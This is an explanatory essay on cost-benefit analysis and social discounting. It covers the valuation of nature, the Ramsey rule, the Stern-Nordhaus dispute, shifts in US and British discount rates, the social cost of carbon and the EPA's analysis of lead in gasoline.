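The survey after BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill shows how hard it is to judge whether people's valuations of nature respond enough to the scale of the harm. Richard Bishop and colleagues (2017) told one group about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost beach trips, and another about all of these plus dead dolphins, turtles and deep-water coral. The first group would pay $136 a household and the second $153, so the survey passed the scope test. Nobody can say whether the extra $17 is a sensible amount for the dolphins, turtles and coral. Researchers can calculate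 the right answer for small risks of death and see how far people fall short of it, but they have no independent figure for nature, so they can't easily tell a considered judgment from scope insensitivity.

### Keeping the method and limiting the price

Amartya Sen accepts most of cost-benefit analysis but rejects its usual way of finding prices. In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), he welcomes the requirement that officials state their values openly and judge policies by their consequences. But he thinks it is a mistake to ask people about a public good as if each of them were buying a private one. How much someone would give to clean up a coast sensibly depends on what everyone else is giving, since her $31 alone would achieve nothing. On Sen's view, the people whose answers produced the $2.8 billion figure may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers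 wanted to ask.

In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), Martha Nussbaum worries that cost-benefit totals hide serious wrongs. Officials always face what she calls the obvious question of what to do. Sometimes they also face a tragic question, whether any of the options is free of serious wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis can help with the obvious question, but it treats the losing side's harm as a cost that the benefits have cancelled. She describes poor parents in India who had to choose between sending a child to school and keeping the child's earnings. The state of Kerala changed school hours and provided a midday meal, so fewer families had to choose. An official who saw only a net benefit would have had less reason to look for that solution. In the filter example, the rule passes easily, but 400 people a year still die. Nussbaum would want the government to acknowledge that it owes them something.

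In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner make a more modest case for the method. They treat it as a rough guide to whether a policy makes people's lives go better overall. In their view, welfare is one of several things that matter, so a rule that fails the test may still be right on grounds of fairness or rights. They think agencies should use the method because it tracks welfare better than the other procedures an agency could realistically follow, and because a president or a court can check an agency that has to show its calculations.

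Their defence requires correcting the prices. Willingness to pay is misleading when people are badly informed, or when differences in income distort what they can offer. Adler and Posner would also leave out money that people offer purely on principle. Someone in Ohio who would pay $31 for Alaska's coast out of a sense of duty may be no better off when the coast is clean, so his $31 is not a measure of his welfare. Excluding such offers would remove much of what the Exxon Valdez survey measured, and leave the protection of remote places to Congress.

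Adler has since argued for replacing dollars with a direct measure of well-being that gives priority to people who are badly off. Such a measure would remove the bias toward the rich, but officials would have to defend explicit comparisons of different people's well-being, which they can leave unstated when they use dollars.

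## How discounting shrinks future harm

Suppose the pollutant in the filter example causes a cancer that kills people 20 years after they breathe it. Each year of filtering still costs $500 million and prevents 100 deaths, valued at $1 billion, but those deaths would have come two decades later. Analysts convert the $1 billion into its present value, the sum today that they treat as equivalent:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

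The benefit shrinks to $554 million at a discount rate of 3% a year, and the rule passes narrowly. At 7% it shrinks to $258 million, about half the cost, so the rule fails.

Over longer periods the choice of rate can matter more than any other number in the analysis. A million deaths 200 years from now count as follows:

| Discount rate | Equivalent deaths today |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 62,000 |
| 2% | 19,000 |
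| 3% | 2,700 |
| 5.5% | 22 |
| 7% | 1.3 |

Sunstein recommends calculation partly because people neglect distant harms, but a government that discounted future deaths at 7% a year would do more to prevent two deaths this year than a million in 200 years. Weitzman (1998) observes in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that people hardly care whether a catastrophe comes in three centuries or four. At a 3% discount rate, however, the later catastrophe counts only one-nineteenth as much.

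### Why there are two rates

One reason to discount is that capital earns a return. If $100 invested today would grow to $107 in a year, a project that costs $100 now should bring at least $107 next year, or the money would do more good elsewhere.

The other reason is that people prefer to consume sooner, because they are impatient and often expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. A saver who accepts 3% interest has shown that $103 next year is worth about $100 to her now.

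In a simple market these two rates would be equal, because people would save until the return on capital just made up for the wait. Taxes create a gap between them. If a new factory earns 7% and taxes take four percentage points, the saver who paid for it gets 3%. Part of the 7% also compensates investors for risk.

The right discount rate for a regulation therefore depends on where its costs fall. If the filters use money that would have built another factory, society loses a 7% return. If households pay through higher prices and buy less, 3% is closer to what they lose. *Circular A-4* (2025), an article about the White House guidance of that name, describes a way to avoid choosing between the two rates. Analysts count each dollar of lost investment as more than a dollar of cost, then discount everything at the consumption rate.

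### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, worked out how much a country should save for its future. Economists now use his result to break the discount rate into parts:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate on consumption, measured in money.
- δ (delta) is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly percentage by which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later.
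- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The exponent of 1.4 in the Biden administration's income weights was an estimate of η.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

To derive the rule, suppose people give up $1 of consumption today and invest it for t years. With continuous compounding it grows to e^(rt) dollars. By then people are richer, so each dollar adds less to their wellbeing, by a factor of e^(−ηgt). That wellbeing also counts for less because it comes later, by a factor of e^(−δt). The investment leaves total wellbeing unchanged when

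e^(rt) × e^(−ηgt) × e^(−δt) = 1

which requires r = δ + ηg. If capital earned more than this, people could raise total wellbeing by saving more, and if it earned less, by saving less.

The ηg term is a claim about inequality, since it gives less weight to a dollar that goes to richer people. If people in the future were poorer than people today, g would be negative, and a dollar of harm to them could count for more than a dollar of harm now.

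### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the British government and called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions. Most earlier economic models had favoured modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, blamed the difference mainly on discounting. These are Stern's parameters and the ones that William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, was using by 2007:

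| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Suppose that emissions today will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. Preventing that damage is worth about $250 billion today at Stern's discount rate and less than $5 billion at Nordhaus's. Like Stern, Nordhaus wanted governments to put a price on carbon emissions. But he thought that money would at first do more good in investments with higher returns, including research on low-carbon technology, and that later, richer generations could afford the deeper cuts.

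Nordhaus argued that δ and η should fit observed market behavior. If capital earns 5.5% and consumption grows by 2%, an η of 1 requires a δ of 3.5%, and an η of 2 requires a δ of 1.5%. Stern, whose values match neither pair, started from ethics and saw no reason to care less about people because they are born later. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) identifies market prices and ethics as the two dominant approaches to choosing a rate. Markets show how living people trade their own money over time, which is weak evidence of what they owe to people who aren't born yet. But a government that ignores market returns may pass over investments that would leave those people better off.

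Nordhaus illustrated what Stern's parameters implied with an imagined flaw in the climate that does no harm until 2200 and then reduces world output by a tiny share every year for ever. In the version he published in 2007, the share was 0.1%, and the parameters implied that people today should be willing to give up 56% of a year's consumption to remove the flaw. With δ at 0.1%, the years after 2200 together carry about 820 times the weight of the present year, so tiny annual losses add up to a large total.

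Nordhaus found this absurd. The people who benefit would be about 12 times as rich as the people who pay, which suggests that the problem is more with Stern's η than with his δ. If η is 2 and δ stays at 0.1%, the most people should pay falls below 0.5% of a year's consumption. Someone can therefore reject Stern's conclusion about this case and still agree with him that future people matter as much as present people.

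### When nobody knows the right rate

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, also doubted Stern's very low discount rate, but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they admitted. He had shown in 1998 that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for the distant future.

Suppose the discount rate will be either 1% or 7% for the next two centuries, with equal probability. Weitzman realized that one should average the present values rather than the rates. A million deaths 200 years from now count as about 137,000 at 1% and as 1.3 at 7%, so on average they count as about 68,000. A constant rate of 1.35% gives the same answer, while the average rate of 4% makes them count as about 390.

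The equivalent rate falls as the period gets longer:

| Years ahead | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1.35% |

For harms about a century away or more, nearly all of the average present value comes from the 1% case rather than the 7% case. Weitzman proved that the effective discount rate keeps falling over time toward the lowest rate that analysts think possible.

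His result holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If a coin toss each year set that year's rate at 1% or 7%, high and low years would mostly cancel out and the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9% forever. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how far lasting uncertainty should lower the rate. The estimate depends heavily on whether interest rates drift indefinitely or eventually return to an average, which the data couldn't show.

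The economist Christian Gollier found that if analysts average what an investment will be worth in 200 years, instead of what a future benefit is worth today, the 7% case dominates and the equivalent rate rises to 6.6%. He and Weitzman resolved the conflict between the two methods in 2010. If returns are high, people will be much richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. Analysts who allow for this get a rate that is lower for more distant years, whichever method they use. Freeman, Groom and Pizer note that Britain and France have adopted such rates.

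### Whether later wellbeing matters less

Ramsey himself thought δ should be zero. He called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight, and blamed the habit on a weak imagination. That makes it the same kind of error as overlooking deaths from smoke because nobody can picture the victims. Many economists once shared his doubts. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen finds broad agreement among moral philosophers that δ should be zero.

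The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the reasons for a positive discount rate in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), and again with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argued that most of these reasons concern something other than time itself. If people in the future will be richer, a government can give less weight to each dollar they gain or lose, and if a predicted harm is uncertain, the government can multiply it by its probability, but neither is a reason to give equal suffering less weight because of its date.

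Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. She lived about 2,050 years ago. At an annual discount rate of only 1%, one death in her time would outweigh more than 700 million deaths today.

Discounting wellbeing also disfavours people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap. If δ is 3%, a daughter born 25 years after her mother counts for less than half as much as her mother did at the same age, although the two may both be alive for decades.

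However, a δ near zero can require large sacrifices from the present generation. In an economy where all income comes from capital that always earns 4%, the Ramsey rule with Stern's δ and η implies that consumption should grow by 3.9% a year. To achieve that, people would have to save 97.5% of their income. Raising η to 2 lowers this to about 49%, which is still more than almost any country saves. Real economies also grow through new technology, which reduces the sacrifice, but the example shows why some economists want a positive δ even though they don't object to treating generations equally in principle.

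Kenneth Arrow, who worried about this burden, suggested that people may care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers. Mogensen reports that Stern called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ with "some traction". Parfit objected that a parent may favour her own child when giving presents but may not poison a stranger's child, so the argument doesn't cover grave harms such as deaths from pollution. He also argued that people owe something even to complete strangers, so the weight given to future people should stop falling at some point, while a constant rate reduces it almost to nothing.

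### Discounting lives like money

Viscusi quotes an example from Heinzerling and Ackerman in which, at a 5% discount rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now matter less than one death today. Many economists reply that the rate reflects what money can earn, not how much later people matter. Suppose $10 million would prevent one death 100 years from now. If invested at 3% instead, it would grow to $192 million by then, enough to prevent 19 deaths at $10 million each.

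Cowen and Parfit accept that money spent on preventing future harm can't be invested, and that the lost return is a real cost. But that return can compensate future victims only if somebody invests the money and keeps it for them. If a government rejects a protective rule and taxpayers spend what they save, the victims get neither protection nor compensation. An analyst can include the lost return among the costs without giving future deaths less weight.

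Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin (1983) identified a problem with discounting money but not lives. A government that can prevent one death today for $10 million could instead invest the money at 3% and prevent 1.03 deaths next year. If it counts both years' deaths equally, it should wait, and a year later it will have the same reason to wait again. This is a good argument against carelessly using different discount rates for money and lives. It is weaker in practice, because money spent next year cannot save people who are dying from smoke now, and preventing a death may become more expensive.

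The price on a life changes over time as well. Trachtenberg, whose argument appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Don't apply positive discount rates to human lives* (2011), says that analysts should discount lives at well below current rates because people will pay more to protect their lives as health spending rises and life improves. If the VSL keeps pace with incomes that grow by 2% a year, a million deaths 200 years from now, discounted at 3%, count as about 142,000 deaths today instead of 2,700.

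Nature may also become more valuable. As people get richer, they can build more cars but not more coral reefs, so reefs should become more valuable relative to cars. In *An even sterner review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) argue that this raises the estimated cost of future climate damage. In *Policymaking for Posterity*, Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) conclude that the greater wealth of later generations may strengthen the case for protecting nature.

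*Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives* (Revesz, 1999) distinguishes two cases that analysts often treat alike. Someone who breathes a carcinogen today and dies in 20 years loses part of her own life, and she can say how much worse it would be to die now. Someone who dies in 200 years can't make that comparison, because the costs and benefits fall on different people. Discounting for the delay may therefore be right in the first case but not in the second.

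Heinzerling objects to discounting the cancer deaths too. In her view, a rule's benefit begins when it reduces people's exposure, because they become safer then. She is right about when the risk falls, but the $10 million figure comes mostly from workers who face a risk of sudden death this year. A person might reasonably pay less to avoid a death 20 years away. How much less depends on that person's preferences, and the return on factories is poor evidence of those.

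### What the experts recommend

To find out how much economists disagree, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, contacted 627 people who had published on the subject in leading economics journals. In 2014, 185 of them answered the numerical questions, about a public project with effects more than 100 years away:

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |
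| δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| η | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth in consumption | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |

More than three-quarters of respondents found a 2% discount rate acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. A broader survey that Weitzman published in 2001 had found a median of 3%, with answers from −3% to 27%.

The experts agreed much less about the reasons. The most common answer for δ was zero, but only 38% chose a figure of 0.1% or below. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's parameters into the Ramsey rule, the average result was 3.5%, more than a percentage point above the average recommendation. Some experts said they had recommended a lower rate because growth is uncertain or nature is becoming scarcer.

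Fewer than a third of the economists contacted gave numbers, though a check on 38 late respondents found no consistent bias. The selection probably left out many in poorer countries. The 2% applies to benefits that analysts have already adjusted for risk, so it doesn't suit every project. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) later surveyed philosophers and found that their answers supported climate policies similar to the economists', for different reasons. Agreement on a rate near 2% helps a government that has to choose one, but it doesn't settle what people owe to later generations.

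### The chance that nobody will be there

Stern's δ of 0.1% represents the chance that something wipes out humanity in any given year, in which case nobody would be alive to benefit from today's sacrifice. It doesn't reflect a preference for earlier wellbeing. Nordhaus thought Stern had only vaguely justified the number, which implies an almost 10% chance of extinction each century.

Someone who thinks all generations matter equally can still discount future deaths for the chance that humanity goes extinct first, because this is an ordinary expected-value calculation. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving for 200 years, so a million deaths at that date count as about 820,000. The chance of extinction alone is therefore a poor justification for a discount rate of 3% or 7%.

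Analysts should estimate such probabilities separately, since they needn't change at a steady yearly rate. A container of nuclear waste may be more likely to leak in 500 years than in 50. A policy can also change the probability. If a programme halved the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%, humanity's chance of surviving for 200 years would rise from 82% to 90%. An analyst who left the 0.1% fixed inside the discount rate would miss this benefit.

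## How governments have changed their discount rates

Most of the economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed found a discount rate of 2% acceptable for effects more than a century away. US agencies used that rate for less than a year. They had used 10% in the 1970s and 1980s, and since February 2025 they have gone back to the 3% and 7% that the White House chose in 2003. The official rate decides how much agencies care today about $1 billion of damage 100 years from now:

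| Rate and year of adoption | Value today |
|---|---|
| 10% (1972) | $73,000 |
| 7% (1992) | $1.2 million |
| 3% (2003, alongside 7%) | $52 million |
| 2% (2023) | $138 million |

The last figure is slightly too low, because the 2023 guidance used smaller rates for distant years.

### From 10% to 2%

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set a discount rate of 10% in 1972 in Circular A-94, its guidance on analysing federal programmes. It took 10% to be the average return on private investment, before tax and after inflation, so a programme had to return at least as much as businesses would have earned with the same money. In October 1992 OMB lowered the rate to 7%, its newer estimate of that return.

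Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, thinks even 7% is too high for this century. He treats it as an after-tax return and calculates that the equivalent market interest rate would be 14%. But OMB described the 7% as a pre-tax return, which implies a market rate of about 10% when inflation is 3%, still far more than a safe bond pays.

In September 2003, under George W. Bush, OMB issued Circular A-4, in which it told agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of every major regulation twice, using a discount rate of 7% in case the costs displaced investment and 3% in case they displaced consumption. The lower rate was based on the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, which are loans to the US government. That yield had averaged about 3% above inflation over the previous 30 years. Agencies could add a calculation at a lower rate for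 effects on later generations, but they still had to show the results at 3% and 7%.

Testing a rule at two discount rates can give officials conflicting results. For example, the version of the filter rule that prevents cancer deaths 20 years later passes a cost-benefit test at 3% but fails at 7%.

In April 2023 the Biden administration proposed a single default rate. As in 2003, OMB averaged bond yields, this time from 1993 to 2022, and got 1.7%. By November it had raised the rate to 2.0%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025) attributes the increase to OMB's switch to a price index that better reflects how shoppers replace goods that have become expensive. Inflation on that index is about 0.3 percentage points lower each year, so the average yield after inflation is 0.3 points higher.

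OMB adopted a schedule of falling discount rates for distant effects, as lasting uncertainty about the right rate would imply. *OIRA Issues Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2023) reports that agencies were to use 2.0% for effects up to 2079, then gradually lower rates, reaching 1.1% for 2164 to 2172. OMB promised to update all the rates every three years.

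OMB also dropped the 7% rate. OMB (2023), its reply to comments on the draft, pointed out that the return on capital includes a reward for risk and profits from market power, so it overstates what society gives up when a rule displaces investment. Agencies would instead discount everything at 2% and give lost investment extra weight as a cost, an adjustment called the shadow price of capital.

Suppose a dollar of lost investment counts as $1.20, and the factories would have invested all the money they spend on filters. The cost rises from $500 million to $600 million, but preventing the cancer deaths 20 years from now is worth $673 million, so the rule still passes. This adjustment raises the cost only once, whereas discounting at 7% reduces the benefit further with every year of delay. After a century, the benefit is worth less than 1% of what it would be at 2%.

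### What the reviewers wanted

OMB received 4,498 public comments on the draft, and a contractor chose nine experts to review it. Their reports appeared together in *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4* (Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues, 2023). One of the nine, the economist Glenn Blomquist, later compared the reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

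Many of the reviewers thought 1.7% looked more precise than the evidence allowed, and most wanted agencies to show results at several rates. They agreed less about the number:

| Reviewer | Suggested rate |
|---|---|
| Kenneth Gillingham | 2% |
| Kip Viscusi | 2%, with results at 3% as well |
| Christina Romer | 2% to 3% |
| William Pizer | 3%, made up of 2% plus 1 point for risk |
| Joseph Cordes | 3%, with a range from 2% to 4% or 5% |
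| Scott Farrow | 3% |
| Glenn Blomquist | at least 3.4% |
| Cary Coglianese | several rates, including 3% |
| Joseph Aldy | several rates, lower than before |

Gillingham, Viscusi and Pizer all accepted a discount rate of 2% before any allowance for risk, and the 2023 circular let agencies account for risk separately. Blomquist therefore overstates the agreement in seeing a near consensus on about 3%.

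Romer and Cordes made the best argument for a higher rate, which was that central banks had deliberately held interest rates down for much of the period OMB averaged, so the average might be a poor guide to future rates. OMB answered that other corrections, such as those for taxes and human impatience, would lower the rate, and that trying to make every correction risked adding new errors. This is a fair reason to keep a simple average, but a weak reason to show only one rate.

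Blomquist stressed that many households face interest rates far above 1.7%. Critics cited studies of used-car buyers and of retiring soldiers choosing between pay packages. Some of these studies implied discount rates as high as 54%. OMB replied that people may make such choices because they are badly informed or short-sighted, and that lenders charge more on credit cards partly because some borrowers never repay. By contrast, Nicholas Stern and others urged OMB to start from ethics rather than markets. OMB declined, so its 2% rate isn't based on Stern's view that future people matter as much as people today.

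In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi regards the increase in the discount rate from 1.7% to 2% as the only consequential change the review made to the draft. Former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis had written to OIRA, in *Former SBCA presidents on Circular A-4* (2023), that some of the guidance departed from the best current economics, though they welcomed other parts.

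### The return of the 2003 circular

On 31 January 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). The order required the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so on 12 February, according to the White House's list of memoranda. Cordes dates the change to January, when Trump signed the order, and Febrizio and colleagues date it to February, when OMB carried it out.

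The 2023 circular had applied to newly proposed rules since March 2024, but to most final rules for only six weeks.

On 8 April 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, also revoked the 2023 edition of Circular A-94 and restored the October 1992 edition (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, Vought, 2025). The White House's list, which runs to late June 2026, contains no later memorandum on Circular A-4. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* uses only the 7% rate for the running account of regulatory costs under Trump's order.

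Trump gave no economic reason for preferring the older rates. He presented the order as a way to cut what Americans spend on complying with regulations. He also revoked the whole circular, including its income weights and its advice on counting effects abroad, so the discount rate may not have been his main target.

The 3% rate in the restored Circular A-4 came from the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, but OMB now expects those bonds to pay about half that. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) forecasts that they will pay 1.6% above inflation and that 30-year bonds will pay 2.0%. These rates are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and Vought specifies that they don't apply to regulation.

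### The social cost of carbon

The effect of these changes on estimates of harm is clearest in climate policy. The social cost of carbon is the estimated present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts project population, income and emissions for up to three centuries, use a climate model to estimate the warming, and price each year's damage, such as lost crops and deaths from heat. They then repeat the calculation with extra carbon dioxide emitted in one year, discount the additional damage to that year, and divide it by the number of extra tonnes.

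Suppose a tonne emitted today causes $1 of damage next year, and the yearly damage grows by 1% a year for 280 years as the world gets richer. The total is worth $17 today at a discount rate of 7%, $50 at 3% and $94 at 2%.

Agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). An interagency group set up under Barack Obama published the first government-wide values in 2010. Converted to 2020 dollars, the main official values for a tonne emitted in 2020 are roughly:

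| Published | Discount rate | Damage counted | Value per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3% | Worldwide | $32 |
| 2016 | 3% | Worldwide | $51 |
| 2017–2020 | 3% | United States only | $7 |
| 2017–2020 | 7% | United States only | $1 |
| 2021 | 3% | Worldwide | $51 |
| 2023 (EPA) | 2% | Worldwide | $190 |

The rise between 2010 and 2016 came from newer versions of the climate models, while the discount rates stayed the same. Most of the fall in Trump's first term came from leaving out damage in other countries, which alone cut the value from $51 to about $7. The 7% rate then removed most of what was left. Obama's group had reported results at 2.5%, 3% and 5% but not at 7%, although Circular A-4 called for it. Some members of Congress later questioned whether the method complied with federal guidance.

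Both the lower rate and new research contributed to the EPA's $190. The EPA and the 2021 interagency group each published a value at 2.5%, so the rise can be split into steps:

| Change | Value per tonne |
|---|---|
| Starting point, with the older models at 3% | $51 |
| Lower the rate to 2.5% | $76 |
| Replace the models | $120 |
| Lower the rate to 2% | $190 |

By this calculation, the discount rate accounts for $95 of the $139 increase, about two-thirds. The new models of population, growth, climate and damage account for the other $44.

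The share of the increase due to the discount rate depends on whether the rate or the models are changed first. New York State had used the older models at 2% and got about $125, so the rate would account for roughly half of the increase. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) presents one of the models the EPA used, which gives $80 at 3% and $185 at 2%. By these figures, the rate accounts for nearly four-fifths of the increase.

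The EPA also estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon in three ways, and at a 2% discount rate the results fell within about $10 of one another. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raised the average from $120 to $340. The discount rate therefore affected the official value much more than the choice of method did.

In 2025 the government largely stopped using the number. Trump had disbanded the interagency group on his first day back in office. When Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, announced that the agency would revisit its estimate, he complained that Biden's officials had used it to advance their climate agenda "in a way that imposed major costs". That complaint is about the policies the number supported and is not evidence that the number was wrong.

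On 5 May, OIRA's acting head told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), he predicted that the occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none", and he told agencies not to do so even where courts require them to count the tonnes. The instruction withdrew the $190 figure, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

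Clark's reason was uncertainty about eight things, including future growth, future technology, the right discount rate, and whether emissions are changing the climate at all. Climate scientists regard the last as settled. The other uncertainties are real, and estimates of damage at temperatures no modern economy has experienced involve a lot of guesswork. But an analyst who is unsure of the discount rate can show the result at several rates, as Obama's group did. Weitzman's work also implies that uncertainty about the rate makes distant damage count for more. As with mercury, leaving the damage out counts it as zero, and none of the EPA's estimates were close to zero.

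### Britain's declining schedule

The British Treasury has used falling rates since 2003. Its Green Book, the manual for judging public spending, sets this schedule:

| Years ahead | Discount rate |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% |
| 201–300 | 1.5% |
| Over 300 | 1.0% |

The starting rate comes from the Ramsey rule, with growth of 2%, an η of 1 and a δ of 1.5%. That δ includes 1% a year for the risk of catastrophe. Taken literally, this would imply a 63% chance of disaster within a century, far above the almost 10% implied by Stern's figure. But the Treasury's allowance covers more than human extinction. It also includes new technology and natural disasters that can wipe out a project's benefits.

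Damage of £1 billion in 100 years is worth £51 million today on the British schedule, almost the same as at a constant 3%. The same damage in 200 years is worth £6.2 million on the schedule and £2.7 million at 3%. Health effects get a lower starting rate of 1.5%, because the Treasury assumes that people will value their health more as they grow richer.

Labour, coalition and Conservative governments all kept this schedule, but that doesn't show it is right. British output per person has grown by far less than 2% a year since the 2008 financial crisis. At 1% growth, the same formula would give a starting rate of 2.5%.

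In 2021 the Treasury decided against a separate discount rate for environmental effects and told analysts to allow for nature becoming more valuable as it gets scarcer. In 2025 a wider review of the Green Book led it to promise an independent review of the discount rate.

### Evidence, elections and distant harms

Partisanship alone doesn't explain the long decline in US rates. OMB made the 1992 and 2003 cuts under Republican presidents, and bond yields kept falling whoever was in office. Obama's Council of Economic Advisers had published a case for lowering the rates by January 2017, but OMB didn't act on it until 2023, under another Democrat. The evidence explains the size of the 2023 cut much better than its timing.

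Dropping the 7% rate and relying on a single default were more open to dispute, and both suited a government that wanted stronger climate rules. A lower rate strengthens the case for any rule whose costs come first and whose benefits come decades later. The 2025 reversal suited a new government that wanted to repeal such rules, because a higher rate gives less weight to the later damage. No new evidence on interest rates supported the reversal.

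For a harm a century away, the reversal cut the value of preventing $1 billion of damage from at least $138 million to $52 million or $1.2 million, depending on the rate used, although nothing about the damage had changed. Preventing such harm often takes decades of steady policy, but a century spans 25 presidential terms. A company deciding whether to build a plant that will run for 40 years has little reason to trust a rule that passes a cost-benefit test only at the current president's rate. Repealing the rule takes longer than changing the rate, because the agency has to go through a new rulemaking and opponents of the repeal can sue.

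As an easy partial remedy, Romer proposed in her review that agencies publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that anyone could apply a different rate. A later administration could still choose 7%, but readers could quickly work out how that choice changed the result.

Fixing a formula in law would do more to prevent sudden reversals. OMB's promise to update its rates every three years lapsed when OMB, under Vought, revoked the circular after 15 months. In 1974, Congress wrote a formula into law for the rate used on dams and other federal water projects. That rate follows Treasury yields and can move by at most a quarter of a percentage point a year. A similar limit would stop a new president from tripling the rate in two weeks, but lowering it from 7% to 2% would have taken 20 years.

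## The record of US analysis on pollution and health

A change in the discount rate that agencies use affects people who breathe polluted air only if it changes a rule. Since the 1980s, cost-benefit analysis has led to more protection in some cases and less in others. Defenders of the method nearly always cite lead in gasoline first.

### Lead in gasoline

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. In 1973, without doing a cost-benefit analysis, the EPA ordered large refiners to remove about 80% of it by 1979. In 1982, at the urging of Reagan's task force on regulatory relief, the agency proposed to give small refiners more time and asked whether to relax the limits for everyone. It dropped these plans after a public outcry. The next year Alvin Alm, the EPA's new deputy head, asked its economists whether to cut lead further.

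Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, gave these estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Medical care and extra teaching for children | 600 |
| Illness and deaths from high blood pressure in men | 5,897 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
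| **Refining costs** | **608** |

To estimate the effect on children, the analysts compared national blood tests from the late 1970s with records of gasoline use. Lead in people's blood rose and fell with lead in gasoline, even from season to season. The analysts predicted that the rule would keep 172,000 children below the level at which health officials recommended follow-up and possible treatment. This would save $600 million, or about $3,500 a child, in medical care and special teaching. They did not put a dollar value on lasting damage to intelligence.

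The EPA declined to rely on the blood-pressure studies because they were so new. Even without them, the rule's benefits exceeded its costs by $1.3 billion. The savings on spark plugs, exhausts and oil changes alone exceeded the refining costs, so the official case for the rule didn't depend on the dollar value placed on a life.

The tightest limit the economists considered had the largest net benefits, and the EPA adopted it. The limit fell from 1.10 grams of lead per gallon to 0.50 in July 1985 and 0.10 in January 1986. The agency did not ban lead in gasoline entirely because some older engines needed a little to protect their valves. According to tests described in GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), they needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon. Joel Schwartz (1994) wrote that the analysis had "neutralized the cost issue", which left the agency and its critics to argue mainly about timing.

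Unusual circumstances contributed to this success. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2005), in *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, point out that the economists could link leaded gasoline to lead levels in blood only because the 1973 rule had already removed so much of the lead. Alm also wanted a case that would prove economic analysis could support regulation as well as oppose it.

Analysts disagree about how typical the case is. When the EPA reviewed 15 of its own analyses, it found that they had supported stricter rules as often as weaker ones, and that the largest gain had come from lead. The economist Richard Morgenstern collected 12 case studies of EPA rules to show what analysis contributed. But when Ackerman and colleagues reviewed them, they found that cost-benefit analysis was crucial to the decision in only two, both about lead.

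### The ozone layer and the Clean Air Act

Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The resulting skin cancers are spread across many people and appear decades later. In 1987 Reagan's officials disagreed over whether to support an international treaty to limit the chemicals. His Council of Economic Advisers calculated that the benefits of limits would far exceed the costs, and the United States backed the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, that year.

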